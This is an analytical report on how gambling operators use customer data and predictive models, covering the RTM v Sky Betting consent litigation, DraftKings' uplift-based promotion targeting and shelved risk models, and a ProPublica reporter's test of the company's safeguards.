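Sky's own witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be those most at risk of harm, or already suffering it, if someone looked at them with complete information and from a safer-gambling perspective. This concession does not establish how many customers were in that position, but it is consistent with the Finnish survey in which 29% of the biggest spenders had gambling problems.

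One customer's case shows how Sky's thresholds could fail, and none of Sky's five grounds of appeal challenged that finding. A single case is not enough to establish how often the thresholds failed.

### What RTM had agreed to

The central issue in the case was consent. British law requires companies to get consent before sending most marketing emails or placing cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a device. Companies also need a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as consent or the processing being necessary for their legitimate interests. Sky relied on consent for its marketing, and on both consent and legitimate interests for its profiling.

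Consent means agreement shown by a statement or clear action. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must prove that it probably met these conditions. The definition stayed essentially the same when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced an older law in May 2018.

The evidence covered three occasions:

| Date | What Sky's records and website showed | What RTM told the court |
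|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | He clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner | He did not open the linked policy |
| 26 July 2017 | He changed his preferences to accept marketing | He did not recall doing so |
| 6 April 2018 | He ticked four boxes to say he had read and accepted new terms and a privacy notice, then kept his existing marketing preferences | He did not remember it, and would have ticked the boxes only to make the material go away |

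Many customers without a gambling problem could give the same answers as RTM. The courts had to decide whether his problem made a legal difference.

### The High Court's answer

Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour on 23 January 2025. She considered what he had actually understood and wanted, whether he had made a free choice about consenting, and whether Sky had enough evidence of his consent.

Collins Rice's reasoning depended mainly on whether the customer had chosen freely. If valid consent required every customer to understand a privacy notice, companies could rarely rely on consent, because people often click past these notices. She avoided that result by reasoning that a person who freely decides not to read the notice has still exercised control over their data, so the law can fairly hold them to that choice.

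She concluded that RTM had not made such a choice. He clicked the buttons without thinking about cookies or marketing, had little idea how Sky used his data, and made decisions about gambling while his judgement was impaired. He had the legal capacity to consent, but in her view his consent was not free enough to meet the standard. She acknowledged that the question might be finely balanced.

Collins Rice found that Sky's 2018 process gave the company a reasonably robust basis for assuming that customers who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But no process could guarantee that every customer had made one, and an operator that marketed gambling knew some recipients would be problem gamblers. She put the remaining legal risk on Sky, which could have let customers gamble without marketing to them.

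Collins Rice also accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. She treated the craving as a reason to doubt that he had freely agreed, though someone who inferred his interests from his choices would take his wanting the marketing as evidence in favour of sending it.

Press coverage of the ruling highlighted the judge's description of Sky's profiling as "parasitic". She meant that the profiling had no purpose apart from the marketing, not that it was exploitative. If the marketing was unlawful, the profiling was too. She also limited her decision to RTM's circumstances and the period in question.

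Flutter, which bought Sky in 2020, said it fundamentally disagreed with the judgment and had made significant changes since RTM was a customer.

### The Court of Appeal's answer

The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the decision on 21 April 2026. Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that the test for consent is objective. A court must look at what the customer did, what the company told them and the general relationship between the two. The court does not consider what was in the customer's mind or whether a gambling problem impaired their choice.

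He based this partly on the wording of the law, which defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes. European case law also supported this view. In a case about an online lottery called Planet 49, the European Union's highest court ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked was not consent. The court required the company to give users enough information to understand how its cookies worked, but did not examine what any particular user had understood.

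Warby also rejected Collins Rice's use of a GDPR provision about a "clear imbalance" between a company and an individual. She had found such an imbalance because RTM was less able than other people to resist Sky's marketing. In his view, the provision concerns the general structure of a relationship, such as that between employer and employee, not one person's condition.

Warby argued that, in practice, no company could be sure of complying with the test Collins Rice had applied in the High Court. Under that test, a seller of alcohol could follow every rule and still break the law because one customer had an addiction it could not have known about. The same would be true if a blackmailer had forced someone to tick the consent box. Warby added that the law normally holds adults with capacity to their unwise decisions, and that the test offered no clear way to tell how much impairment was too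 much.

Sky and the Information Commissioner, who joined the appeal to assist the court, had proposed a compromise under which a gambling problem could affect consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The court went further in the industry's favour than Sky had asked and ruled that the company's knowledge was also irrelevant to consent. Warby reasoned that courts would otherwise have to investigate the state of mind of both the customer and the company, and that companies might have to prove they had no reason to suspect a problem.

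The argument that compliance is impossible is strong for a company that cannot know its customers' problems, but weaker for an operator that updates 500 data points about each customer. Still, "consent" has to mean the same thing for a bookmaker as for a newsletter, and the court was reluctant to broaden its meaning to cover gaps in gambling regulation.

Vulnerability can still matter in data protection law after this decision. Warby suggested that a customer's agreement might be ambiguous if the customer had told the company about a condition that cast real doubt on their ability to choose. Processing could also be unfair, even with consent, if the company knew or should have known that something was overriding the customer's will. A breach of a Gambling Commission code might be relevant there. RTM had not argued his case this way.

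The appeal also succeeded on procedural grounds. Neither side had argued for Collins Rice's test at trial, and the court held that Sky had not had a fair chance to answer it.

### What the appeal changed about the facts

Collins Rice had hesitated to find that RTM opted in to marketing on 26 July 2017, because there was little evidence of what he did. The Court of Appeal held that she should have found he ticked a box. Sky had recorded a change, a random system fault was improbable, and nobody had suggested another likely explanation.

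It also rejected her finding that Sky used cookies to personalise its direct marketing. Sky's evidence was that cookie data helped it target advertisements on social media and other companies' websites. RTM's complaint concerned emails, phone calls and offers on Sky's own sites, and there was no evidence that Sky used cookie data for those. Cookie banners therefore look like weak protection against the profiling at issue, since Sky would still have had a full record of a customer's bets even if the customer had refused every cookie.

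The finding that the profiling was unlawful could not stand either, because it depended on the other conclusions. But Sky's barrister conceded that a gambling company could not rely on its legitimate interests to market to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" that the person was one. Collins Rice had made no finding that Sky had such grounds in RTM's case.

If courts interpreted those words as covering only customers whom an operator had already flagged, a poor detection model would help the operator legally, because the operator would know about fewer problem gamblers. If courts held that the records themselves can provide grounds to know, an operator would have less to gain from leaving them unexamined.

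### The Information Commissioner's reprimand

Sky conceded that the way it obtained consent to cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate. In September 2024 the Information Commissioner reprimanded the company for processing people's data through advertising cookies without their consent. A reprimand is a formal criticism and carries no fine.

The regulator acted after a submission from the campaign group Clean Up Gambling and the law firm AWO, which drew on an investigation by the research group Cracked Labs. It found that tracking code on the Sky Bet website led to around 40 marketing cookies from other companies being set without users' valid consent, according to Decision Marketing.

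The reprimand covered little of what RTM had complained about. It concerned the sharing of data with advertising companies over about seven weeks between January and March 2023, long after Sky had suspended his account. The Commissioner did not rule on the models that Sky built from customers' bets, and found no evidence that Sky had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, as Computer Weekly notes.

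### What remains undecided

The Court of Appeal set aside the judgment in RTM's favour but did not rule that Sky had acted lawfully. It said the case must return to the High Court, with further argument about which issues to send back. RTM still had claims that Sky processed his data unfairly and broke other data protection principles.

Warby also left two questions about consent for later argument. One was whether RTM's July 2017 opt-in met the legal criteria under the objective test. The other was whether Collins Rice's favourable remarks about the 2018 process amounted to a finding that the consent Sky obtained through it was valid.

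On 28 September 2026, the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists the issues he raised, but not which of them the court agreed to hear. The main issue is whether consent has a subjective element. The others are when the Court of Appeal may decide an issue without submissions from one of the parties and when it may send a case back to a different judge. The objective test binds lower courts for now, but the Supreme Court may change it.

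Even if RTM won completely on liability, he might not recover much of what he lost. 5 Essex Chambers' *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (2025) pointed out soon after the High Court ruling that he would still face the problem of causation. Suppose he lost £1,000 in a month and would have lost £700 without Sky's emails. The emails would have cost him £300, but Sky's records would show only the £1,000 loss. He could also seek compensation for distress, which is harder to put a figure on.

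RTM had an account but received no direct marketing during his first three months with Sky. That period allows a rough comparison, but it cannot show whether the marketing changed his gambling, which might have become worse anyway. A propensity score cannot show this either. Sky could have estimated the average effect of its emails by withholding them from a random group of customers and comparing that group's losses with everyone else's, but RTM would still have to prove what the emails did to him.

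## DraftKings: predicting who will bet more after a promotion

In 2023 DraftKings, one of the largest online betting companies in the United States, tested a model that estimated which casino players would bet more because of a promotion. The company could then send more promotions to those players and fewer to everyone else. Sky's propensity models had identified customers who were likely to do something, such as bet during a match, without estimating whether an offer would make a difference.

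The New York Times described the model on 19 September 2026 in *How DraftKings Uses A.I. to Target the Gamblers Likeliest to Lose*. According to CzechCrunch's *AI pomáhá sázkovému kolosu vytipovat problémové gamblery*, the reporters obtained internal documents and spoke to more than 40 former employees, many of whom asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. Former employees said that DraftKings had shelved several attempts to predict gambling problems. DraftKings disputes the story, and ReadWrite notes that no court has established the claims.

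### What promotions cost DraftKings

DraftKings began with fantasy sports, in which people pick imaginary teams of real players and compete on how those players perform. It moved into ordinary betting after the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sports betting in 2018. It had 5 million customers in 2022 and 11 million in 2026. Online casino games now bring in a third of its revenue, although it can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates, according to Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026).

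In 2025 DraftKings gave away about $3 billion in promotions and took about $8.7 billion in gross revenue from online sports betting and casino games, according to Citizens Bank figures cited in El Diario NY's *DraftKings usó IA para identificar a los apostadores que más perdían* (2026). Promotions therefore cost about a third of gross revenue, or roughly $270 per customer.

Internal documents showed that DraftKings had not known exactly which customers were worth the money it spent on promotions. A free bet brings the company nothing if the customer would have bet just as much without it.

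### The 2023 test

In mid-2023 DraftKings asked Jayden Butts, a data analyst, to find out whether a new machine learning model could predict which customers would bet more after a promotion. Data scientists had trained it on historical data, and Butts tested it on about 5,000 online casino players.

Each week the model used a customer's recent activity, including how often they bet, their account balance and their losses, to calculate a score. Staff called this score "elasticity", the economist's word for how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. DraftKings classed customers with below-average scores as "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives, while "elastic" customers remained candidates for promotions. Butts told the Times that the core question was whether a customer would give the company more than it gave them, and that if so, the approach was to "open the floodgates".

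El Diario NY describes the score as an estimate of how much more a customer would bet after an incentive, while Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, describes it as a ranking of players by how much they would lose per promotion. On casino games, ranking customers by extra stakes is roughly the same as ranking them by extra losses, even if nobody at the company is looking for losing customers. At a 10% house edge, a customer who stakes $500 more loses $50 more on average.

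DraftKings gradually extended the system beyond the first 5,000 players. Six former employees said it also refined similar methods for sports betting. An executive told investors that data science had improved margins on promotion-driven sports bets by 13% in 2025. DraftKings could have achieved some of that improvement by no longer giving free bets to people who would have placed the same bets anyway, so it doesn't prove that customers gambled more.

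### How an uplift model scores a customer

A model like this is an uplift model, and its score is the difference between two predictions about the same person over the same period:

uplift = expected net revenue with the offer − expected net revenue without it

Suppose the house edge is 10% and the offer costs the company $20. Customers A and B would each stake $1,000 next month without the offer, while customer C would stake $10,000.

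| Customer | Stakes without offer | Stakes with offer | Expected net revenue without offer | Expected net revenue with offer | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,100 | $100 | $110 − $20 = $90 | −$10 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,600 | $100 | $160 − $20 = $140 | +$40 |
| C | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 − $20 = $980 | −$20 |

A bets more after receiving the offer, but not enough to cover its cost. The company should send it only to B.

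A model that predicted total spending would instead rank C first by a wide margin, and it could not distinguish A from B, who spend the same without the offer. An uplift model ranks C last because the company would be paying $20 for bets it would get anyway. Uplift modelling can therefore mean fewer promotions for some of the heaviest gamblers, whereas a VIP scheme based on spending would give C the most.

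The offer pays for itself when the extra stakes, multiplied by the house edge, exceed its cost. At the 4.2% margin that British operators kept on gaming, a customer has to stake an extra $476 to cover a $20 offer, which takes 40 minutes at one $1 spin every five seconds. At the 8.7% margin on sport and racing, a customer who places $10 bets has to make 23 more of them, which few people do on impulse in one evening. This difference may help to explain DraftKings' finding, in a 2023 research memo, that revenue from online slots had the highest elasticity.

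### Why an uplift model needs random tests

The company can observe what B stakes with the offer or without it, but not both. If B receives the offer, the company has to estimate from other people's betting what B would have staked without it.

Comparing customers who got offers with customers who did not can be badly misleading. Suppose a company sends promotions mostly to its active customers, who lose $150 a month on average, while the rest lose $60. The promotions seem to bring in an extra $90 a month per customer, but the active customers might have lost $150 anyway. If the company instead sends offers mainly to customers who are already betting less, those customers will lose less than average, and a useful offer can look worthless.

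Random assignment solves this problem. If software chooses at random who gets the offer, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things the company cannot see, such as wealth or a gambling problem. Any difference in later betting that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the offer.

An analyst can turn such a test into individual scores by training one model on the customers who got the offer and another on those who did not. The analyst then runs both models on each current customer, and the difference between the two predictions is that customer's score, called the uplift. In effect, it measures how much the offer changed the behaviour of similar people in the test.

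These scores are much less certain than the average effect. Suppose the standard deviation of monthly losses, a measure of their spread, is $200. A test on 5,000 customers, half of whom get the offer, measures the average effect to within about $11 either way. For a type of customer with only 250 people in the test, the margin is about $50, which is more than the $40 gain from customer B. A company can still profit from uncertain scores if they are right on average across millions of customers.

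Training on historical data, as DraftKings did, can work if the company made some past offers at random. Otherwise, its elasticity scores may partly reflect which customers received promotions in the past. DraftKings has not published its training method, so outsiders cannot tell how well the scores separated the effect of an offer from customers' usual heavy betting.

### Why the score can favour people with gambling problems

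B's score, an uplift of $40, doesn't depend on why B staked an extra $600. B may have enjoyed a new slots game and be able to afford the extra $60 in expected losses, or B may have lost the rent money and used the bonus to try to win it back.

A model trained on this outcome can therefore favour people with gambling problems even without a variable for addiction. This requires only that such people respond more strongly to offers than other customers do, and that their accounts look different in the data. The second condition is likely met here, since frequent betting and mounting losses can be markers of harm and the DraftKings model used both frequency and losses as inputs.

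The first condition greatly affects who gets the offers. Suppose 400 of 10,000 customers have a gambling problem, and 30% of them respond as strongly as B, compared with 5% of the other 9,600. That gives 120 strong responders with a gambling problem and 480 without. If the company sends offers only to these 600 people, a fifth of the recipients have a gambling problem, compared with 4% of all customers. If both groups responded at the same rate, the share would stay at 4%.

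Butts, who worked on the model, told the Times that a problem gambler would be the best investment in purely financial terms. This is an inference about the company's incentives, and whether it is right depends on how far ahead the company looks. Suppose promotions cause one customer to lose an extra $20 a month for five years, a total of $1,200, and another to lose an extra $150 a month for four months, a total of $600, before self-excluding. The first customer is worth twice as much to the company, but a model trained on a single month's results would rank the second far higher. Betting executives say that protecting customers is integral to their companies' long-term success. They may be right over a long enough period, but a model trained on short-term revenue would not account for that.

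### What former staff said about safeguards

Two former analysts independently proposed safeguards to stop the model from targeting vulnerable customers. Managers refused, saying another part of the company was responsible for protecting customers, according to CzechCrunch. Defector reports that two former employees who raised concerns about exploiting problem gamblers were told not to add any protections.

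As a basic safeguard, the company could easily have removed everyone who showed strong markers of harm before ranking customers for promotions. British rules already require operators to stop marketing to such customers.

The managers' division of labour is not unreasonable in itself. Britain's VIP rules separate the same two jobs, but they require companies to suspend the VIP status of a customer who fails a check. If DraftKings' marketing system had no safeguard of its own, customers depended on the responsible gaming department to stop the promotions. That department has about 50 of the company's 5,000 employees.

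One former analyst, speaking anonymously, said that customers who lost more received more in promotions to keep them playing. Another former employee, who left in 2024, said the system was as predatory as it sounded. These serious accusations come from people who worked with the data, but they are much harder to check than the internal documents or Butts's description of the test.

The Times also reported on Bryan Biehl, who lost about $70,000 gambling online, more than half of it with DraftKings. Biehl began therapy in late 2024 and saw the company's emails as a relapse risk. DraftKings sent him 40 promotions in the first two weeks of December. He gave in for the last time on Christmas Eve, then put himself on self-exclusion lists. The volume of emails does not show that an elasticity score had selected him, since he might have received just as many if DraftKings had sent the same promotions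 to every lapsed customer.

### The shelved risk models

In mid-2024 Nestor Hernandez, a data scientist at DraftKings, began work on a model to identify customers who were likely to develop gambling problems. It used the same betting data as the marketing systems, including deposits, withdrawals and attempts to win back losses. Hernandez said the company could predict a problem days or weeks ahead and act on the prediction.

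Hernandez left for personal reasons in November 2024, and a team that included another data scientist, Jake Shannin, continued the work. Shannin told the Times that even simple rules gave a "better-than-guessing sense" of whether a customer would need an intervention.

That is a modest claim, since even a model with an AUROC of 0.55 is better than guessing. A model with an AUROC of 0.79, like the self-exclusion model described earlier, is far more useful. The model's usefulness also depends on how the team defined "needing an intervention". If it meant that the company's existing system later flagged the customer, the model would mostly have found the same people sooner and done less for those the existing system never caught.

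In early 2025, the team prepared to present its work to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gaming officer. DraftKings cancelled the meeting on the day it was scheduled and shelved the project. Two former employees said the company had also shelved two other attempts to build similar models.

By contrast, competitors FanDuel, Fanatics and PrizePicks use outside companies' tools to detect risky play, according to CzechCrunch. Phil Sherwood, who runs responsible gaming at PrizePicks, said that without such technology he could not honestly claim to be doing the best for players.

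In a letter to Congress, FanDuel (2026) described a system that projects how much each customer will deposit. When a deposit exceeds the projection by a certain multiple, the system asks the customer to consider lowering it or setting a limit. At a larger multiple, the customer must do one or the other. The projection adjusts to each person's habits, unlike the fixed thresholds that failed RTM at Sky, but someone who already gambles too much may have a high projection.

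A company also might not act on a prediction. A former FanDuel employee told CBS News that colleagues said they knew what they should do but did not want to slow customers down.

### DraftKings' defence of its promotions

A DraftKings spokesperson called the investigation's premise false. The company says it directs offers to customers based on their sustained engagement, not their losses. Kalani added that its tools are no different from other companies' marketing tools, and that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment.

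Executives repeated the denial in stronger terms over the following weeks. Jason Robins, the chief executive, said it was "completely false" that the company targets losing gamblers who have gambling problems, according to TheWrap's *DraftKings CEO Says New York Times Has Been Writing 'Slanderous' Stories* (2026). He said DraftKings had sent the Times almost 20 pages of documents and the newspaper had refused to print any of them. Co-founder Paul Liberman told Louisiana's gambling regulator in October that the company does not use AI to target losing gamblers "by any means", according to ProPublica's *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*. A spokesperson later said the company also does not use AI to target people based on indicators of problem gambling.

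Some of the coverage is unfair to DraftKings. CzechCrunch's headline says that AI helps the company pick out problem gamblers, but the former employees described a model that predicted which customers would bet more after a promotion. Nobody has produced evidence that DraftKings built a model to find addicts and sell to them.

Still, the denials do not refute most of the criticism. In any game with a house edge, "sustained engagement" increases a customer's expected losses. DraftKings could select customers for their engagement without looking at their past results and still send its offers to the people it expects to lose the most in response. Similarly, a company that does not use signs of problem gambling to choose customers may still choose many people who show them, unless it uses those signs to exclude people.

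The former employees say that losses were among the model's inputs and that people who lost more got larger promotions. DraftKings directly contradicts this, saying that losses do not determine its offers. Both accounts may be accurate for different years, since the 2023 test took place more than three years before these denials and the company kept changing its methods.

Kalani's comparison with other companies is right about the technique, since retailers also want not to give discounts to people who would have paid full price. But as RTM's case showed, a gambling customer may be responding to a promotion out of compulsion.

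### DraftKings' defence of its safeguards

Kalani told the Times that company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. She said they had evaluated the approach and found that it "wasn't evidence-based", and that the company's existing system was a "better methodology". DraftKings added that it is primarily committed to approaches that demonstrably help customers, not to adopting technology for its own sake.

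Robins said the company "got rid of a model that wasn't working" and replaced it with a better system, whereas Kalani said it had kept its existing system. Robins may have been referring to another model, but neither account explains why DraftKings cancelled the meeting at which Shannin's team was going to present its findings.

There is a reasonable case for caution. An accurate prediction helps a customer only if the company has a useful way to act on it, and a model that wrongly flags thousands of people could annoy them or lead them to ignore warnings. If Kalani meant this by "evidence-based", the natural next step would have been a trial. DraftKings had run one with thousands of customers to test whether the promotion model worked.

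The existing system detects certain triggers, such as suspicious deposits, and sends the customer messages. Robins said that the company sometimes asks or forces people to set limits and that it blocks some accounts. Customers can also pause their own accounts for three to 364 days. CzechCrunch notes that this approach responds only once a problem is visible and relies heavily on customers' judgement about themselves. Mark Gottlieb, a lawyer who has worked on lawsuits against betting companies, doubts that someone struggling with addiction will listen to a rational suggestion to stop.

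DraftKings has released little evidence that its method works better. When a member of the Louisiana board asked how many accounts it had closed, Kalani said it had closed 175 in the state that year, but Kalani did not know how many customers it had there. The closures probably affected less than 1% of its Louisiana customers, since 175 would be 1% of only 17,500 and DraftKings has 11 million customers nationally. Even an accurate percentage would not show whether it had closed the right accounts, or closed them early enough.

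One customer's experience suggests that earlier prediction might not have been enough. ProPublica's *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports* describes Joe Early, a restaurant manager who lost nearly $100,000. As his losses grew, he crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers, so the company already had warning signs, as Betway did with Customer B. DraftKings sent him nearly 300 responsible gaming messages, but it also sent him promotions and gave him VIP status.

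### What the published evidence cannot settle

Much of the dispute depends on records that only DraftKings holds. In November 2026 the company answered three Democratic members of Congress who had asked about its VIP programme and use of AI. It again denied targeting customers likely to lose but withheld figures on losses and revenue, according to *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026).

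The first unknown is how DraftKings now chooses customers for promotions. Hernandez and at least one of the anonymous analysts left in 2024, so neither can have first-hand knowledge of the current system. The 13% improvement in margins suggests that the company still uses data to direct its offers, but it doesn't show which data or what the software is designed to maximise. ReadWrite's *Sportsbook AI Marketing* reports that a Massachusetts inquiry has asked every licensed mobile sportsbook in the state these questions, including whether larger losses make a customer more likely to receive an offer.

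It is also unclear whether people with gambling problems were more common among the "elastic" customers. DraftKings could easily check this by counting how many customers with high and low scores in 2023 later self-excluded. Self-exclusion is an imperfect measure of gambling problems, but a much higher rate among high scorers would be strong evidence that the model tended to give people at risk higher scores.

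High scorers might have developed problems without the promotions, so whether the promotions caused harm is a separate question. The kind of randomized test that uplift models need could answer it too. The company would only have to count self-exclusions as well as revenue in each group.

That test would need to be much larger than the one in 2023. If 1% of customers who receive no promotions self-exclude within a year, and 1.4% of those who receive them do, a test of 5,000 people split evenly would produce about 25 cases in one group and 35 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500,000 people, the figures would be about 2,500 and 3,500, too large a difference to plausibly be chance. DraftKings has enough customers for such a test, but deliberately sending promotions to people already showing signs of harm would be hard to justify.

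Lawyers and regulators may force the disclosure of some of this information. Baltimore had already sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025, accusing them of using machine learning to exploit vulnerable gamblers, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427*. After the Times story, a customer named Daniel Vest filed a proposed class action over the promotion model, and investigators for New York's attorney general contacted former employees.

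Louisiana's regulator has gone furthest in tying the issue to the company's licence. It gave DraftKings a conditional four-month extension instead of a five-year renewal, and required written answers about its use of AI. The regulator had found no evidence of a violation at the time, and will hold a renewal hearing on 18 February 2027, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings Louisiana License Extension* (2026).

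## A reporter's test of DraftKings' safeguards

In April 2026 Jake Pearson, a reporter for the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, opened a DraftKings account to find out whether the company would stop him if he bet like a problem gambler. Former employees had described DraftKings' models. Pearson's test shows the warnings and offers one customer received, but not which software or employee chose them.

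### How the test worked

For *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), Pearson asked a panel of addiction specialists, recovering gambling addicts and professional sports bettors which of problem gamblers' habits to imitate. He chased losses, deposited often, bet for hours at a time and raised the size and frequency of his bets. He also placed many microbets, which are bets on single events within a game, such as the next pitch in baseball. One of his experts compared microbets to a slot machine because they finish so quickly.

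ProPublica gave the reporter a budget of $22,000. He used his own name and debit card, and told DraftKings he was a reporter. He bet moderately for a week, then began to chase losses. Over about ten weeks he placed roughly 1,000 bets. About half were rounds of blackjack played in one weekend in New Jersey, where online casino games are legal.

### How much he lost

Published figures for Pearson's losses vary because they come from different points in the test. He was down $4,671 after a month and about $12,500 after six weeks. In mid-June he bet $10,000 on the New York Knicks to win a basketball game. The Knicks won the game and the championship, leaving him a couple of thousand dollars ahead. His final net loss was $10,700, according to Marketplace's *What are sports betting apps doing to help problem gamblers?* (2026), so he must have lost roughly $13,000 after the Knicks' win.

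The $21,600 he deposited in less than eight weeks is not his loss either, because much of it came back as winnings that he bet again. ProPublica updated the original article on 4 November, but its social media text still rounds the final loss to $10,000.

ProPublica's *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account* says the reporter became a VIP after losing about $6,000, while the original article says he became one after depositing $5,800. The original is more plausible, because he reported a loss of only $4,671 about a week later.

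The order in which the messages arrived is more informative about DraftKings' safeguards than the final loss, which is a poor measure because it depends heavily on a single basketball game.

### Warnings, promotions and the VIP invitation

DraftKings invited Pearson to try out for its VIP scheme before it had shown him a single warning in the app.

| Date in 2026 | What Pearson did | What DraftKings did next |
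|---|---|---|
| Late April | Lost nearly $1,800 in one night of loss chasing | Invited him to a VIP trial the next day |
| 25 April | Reached $2,500 in total deposits | Showed him a notice that New York law requires |
| 7 May | Lost more bets | Showed a video suggesting a break, then promoted baseball microbets hours later |
| Mid-May | Had deposited $5,800 in three weeks | Made him a VIP and assigned him a host |
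| Late May | Lost nearly $4,500 in 24 hours | Suggested a break again |
| Late May | Set limits on his time and deposits | Sent the first of four promotions half an hour later |
| Early June | Barred himself for three days | Blocked his login and stopped sending alerts |
| Within a week of his return | Asked his host for a bonus | Added $1,250 in betting credit to his deposit |

Pearson received the notice on 25 April because New York requires betting apps to notify every customer whose total deposits reach $2,500, regardless of how they bet. New Jersey's rule is stricter, because the operator must freeze betting until the customer has seen the options for setting limits or closing the account. But New Jersey does not require another freeze if deposits keep rising, according to Defector's *How Much Protection Do Online Sportsbooks Owe Their Patrons?*. One DraftKings customer there passed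 $2,500 in about February 2020 and was depositing an average of more than $65,000 a month in 2023, according to a lawsuit by the customer's family.

Pearson's behaviour probably triggered the other two warnings in the table, since both followed heavy losses and told him to take a break after losing. Kalani, DraftKings' responsible gaming chief, told him that the notices he received were appropriate for his behaviour. The company counted 32 notices, but that includes emails that go to every customer. On 14 of the 71 days he gambled, Pearson saw notices in the app about his betting.

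On 7 May the company offered him a 20% boost to his winnings on an unlimited number of baseball microbets, each up to $250. He had lost quickly on the same kind of bet at a baseball stadium three days earlier. DraftKings could have avoided this with a simple rule that paused promotions for a few days after a warning. Pearson described the sequence to Kalani, who said she would take it back to her team for review.

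The timing does not prove that Pearson received the VIP invitation because he was chasing losses. Mint's *A psychiatrist tried to quit gambling. Betting apps kept her hooked* reports that operators assign hosts to gamblers based on how much they wager. If DraftKings selected Pearson that way, someone who bet just as much without chasing losses would have received the same email. But British rules would have required DraftKings to check his finances and look for signs of harm before inviting him.

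### Why DraftKings tries out its VIPs

The trial, called the VIP Showcase, lasts three weeks and includes a new promotion each week. According to ProPublica, it helps the company tell whether a customer is a big spender or a "sharp", a skilled bettor who looks for odds that are too generous.

DraftKings has good reason to check, because a promotion can turn a losing bet into a profitable one. Suppose a customer bets $250 on an event with a 50% chance of happening, at odds that pay $225 in winnings. The customer expects to lose:

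0.5 × $250 − 0.5 × $225 = $12.50

With a 20% boost, the winnings rise to $270 and the customer expects to gain $10. A sharp could take the boosted bets and ignore everything else. The company therefore wants to give the offer to people who will also make plenty of bets at ordinary odds.

Customers in the scheme earn credits called crowns and climb through five tiers: bronze, silver, gold, diamond and onyx. They earn crowns faster by betting at long odds. Many of those bets are parlays, which combine several predictions and pay out only if all of them are right. A parlay compounds the operator's advantage. If the house edge on each of five unrelated predictions is 5%, a customer who combines them can expect to get back 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the stake. The edge on the parlay is therefore about 23%, which raises the expected loss on a $250 bet from $12.50 to $57.

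On 16 May, after DraftKings sent him an offer to double his winnings, Pearson bet $250 on a five-part parlay. He got one part right. He later wondered whether he would have spent the money without the promotion, which is what an elasticity score is meant to estimate.

The VIP host offered to look for perks suited to Pearson's account and to send him reminders about responsible gaming. Until June, the perks were a year's subscription to the sports broadcaster ESPN and many promotions. As Pearson's deposits grew, the amounts on the app's quick-deposit buttons rose to $500, $750 and $950.

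### How operators restrict winning customers

When operators identify a sharp, they usually lower that person's maximum bet. Massachusetts regulators found that operators had limited an average of 0.64% of the state's bettors as of December 2024. Winning customers were more likely than losing ones to be limited.

Operators can therefore pick out a very small group of customers and treat each of them differently. They can also intervene in a single bet. Pearson repeated his behaviour on FanDuel for a week, and while there he tried to bet $500 on Malaysia to win a cricket match. A win would have netted him $11,000. FanDuel made him lower the stake and later would not say whether it did so to protect him or itself.

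Pearson argues that companies could do the same for customers who are going deeper into debt. They could lower those customers' limits, but identifying them is harder. An operator can judge a bettor's skill against odds that it set itself, but much of the evidence of harm, such as unpaid rent, doesn't appear in the betting account.

An operator would also have more reason to act on a model that finds sharps than on an equally accurate one that finds people with gambling problems. If it misses a sharp, it loses money. If it misses someone with a gambling problem, the customer bears most of the harm, and if it wrongly restricts a heavy loser, it gives up revenue.

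### What happened after he set limits

In late May, after his losses on tennis, Pearson limited himself to two hours a day on the app and $100 in deposits every 24 hours. DraftKings sent him four promotions that day anyway. Kalani did not think the promotions undermined Pearson's limits, because customers who use the tools also like getting the offers other people get.

Some customers surely set limits to keep to a budget, not because they are in trouble, and DraftKings says it wants people to use its tools without stigma. Just over 8% of its active customers in Massachusetts were using them in April. But Pearson set his limits minutes after the company had warned him about heavy losses, which is much stronger evidence of a problem than a new customer setting a budget.

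He lost another couple of thousand dollars on tennis, then chose a three-day "cool-off", during which customers cannot log in. This worked much better. For several days after he returned, he received no push alerts, some of his usual bonuses were unavailable, and the quick deposit buttons had gone back to $10, $20 and $50. *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts*, a newsletter article, reports anecdotally that companies often offer returning customers a deposit match (extra credit in proportion to what they pay in), but DraftKings' automated systems did not offer Pearson one.

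The human host was easier to persuade. On 8 June Pearson asked for credit in return for a large deposit, and the host put him off at first. When he asked again, for a free bet, the host added $1,250 to a deposit of $5,000, according to Novaknown's *DraftKings Gave a VIP $1,250 in Betting Credits After a Gambling Cool-Off* (2026). The deposit was his largest so far and 50 times the daily limit he had chosen in May, so that limit must no longer have been in force.

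Kalani saw no problem with the credit, because Pearson had made the first contact and any customer could have received the same offer. Pearson pushed for the credit, so it is weaker evidence than the promotions he never asked for. But asking for a bonus soon after a cool-off might be a sign of relapse, and a host who is supposed to send reminders about responsible gaming should be alert to it.

### How far one account can go

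DraftKings' main reply is that nobody should draw broad conclusions from a single account. Statistically, this is right. If the safeguards missed only one in 20 customers who bet like Pearson, a single test would still have a 5% chance of finding a failure. His result shows that such failures can happen but gives almost no idea how common they are.

The test also had no comparison account. A better test would use many accounts with the same deposits, with bettors chasing losses on half of them and betting steadily on the other half. Researchers could then see whether loss chasing brought more warnings, more promotions or both. Pearson had left all the app's notifications on, so he probably received more alerts than many customers do.

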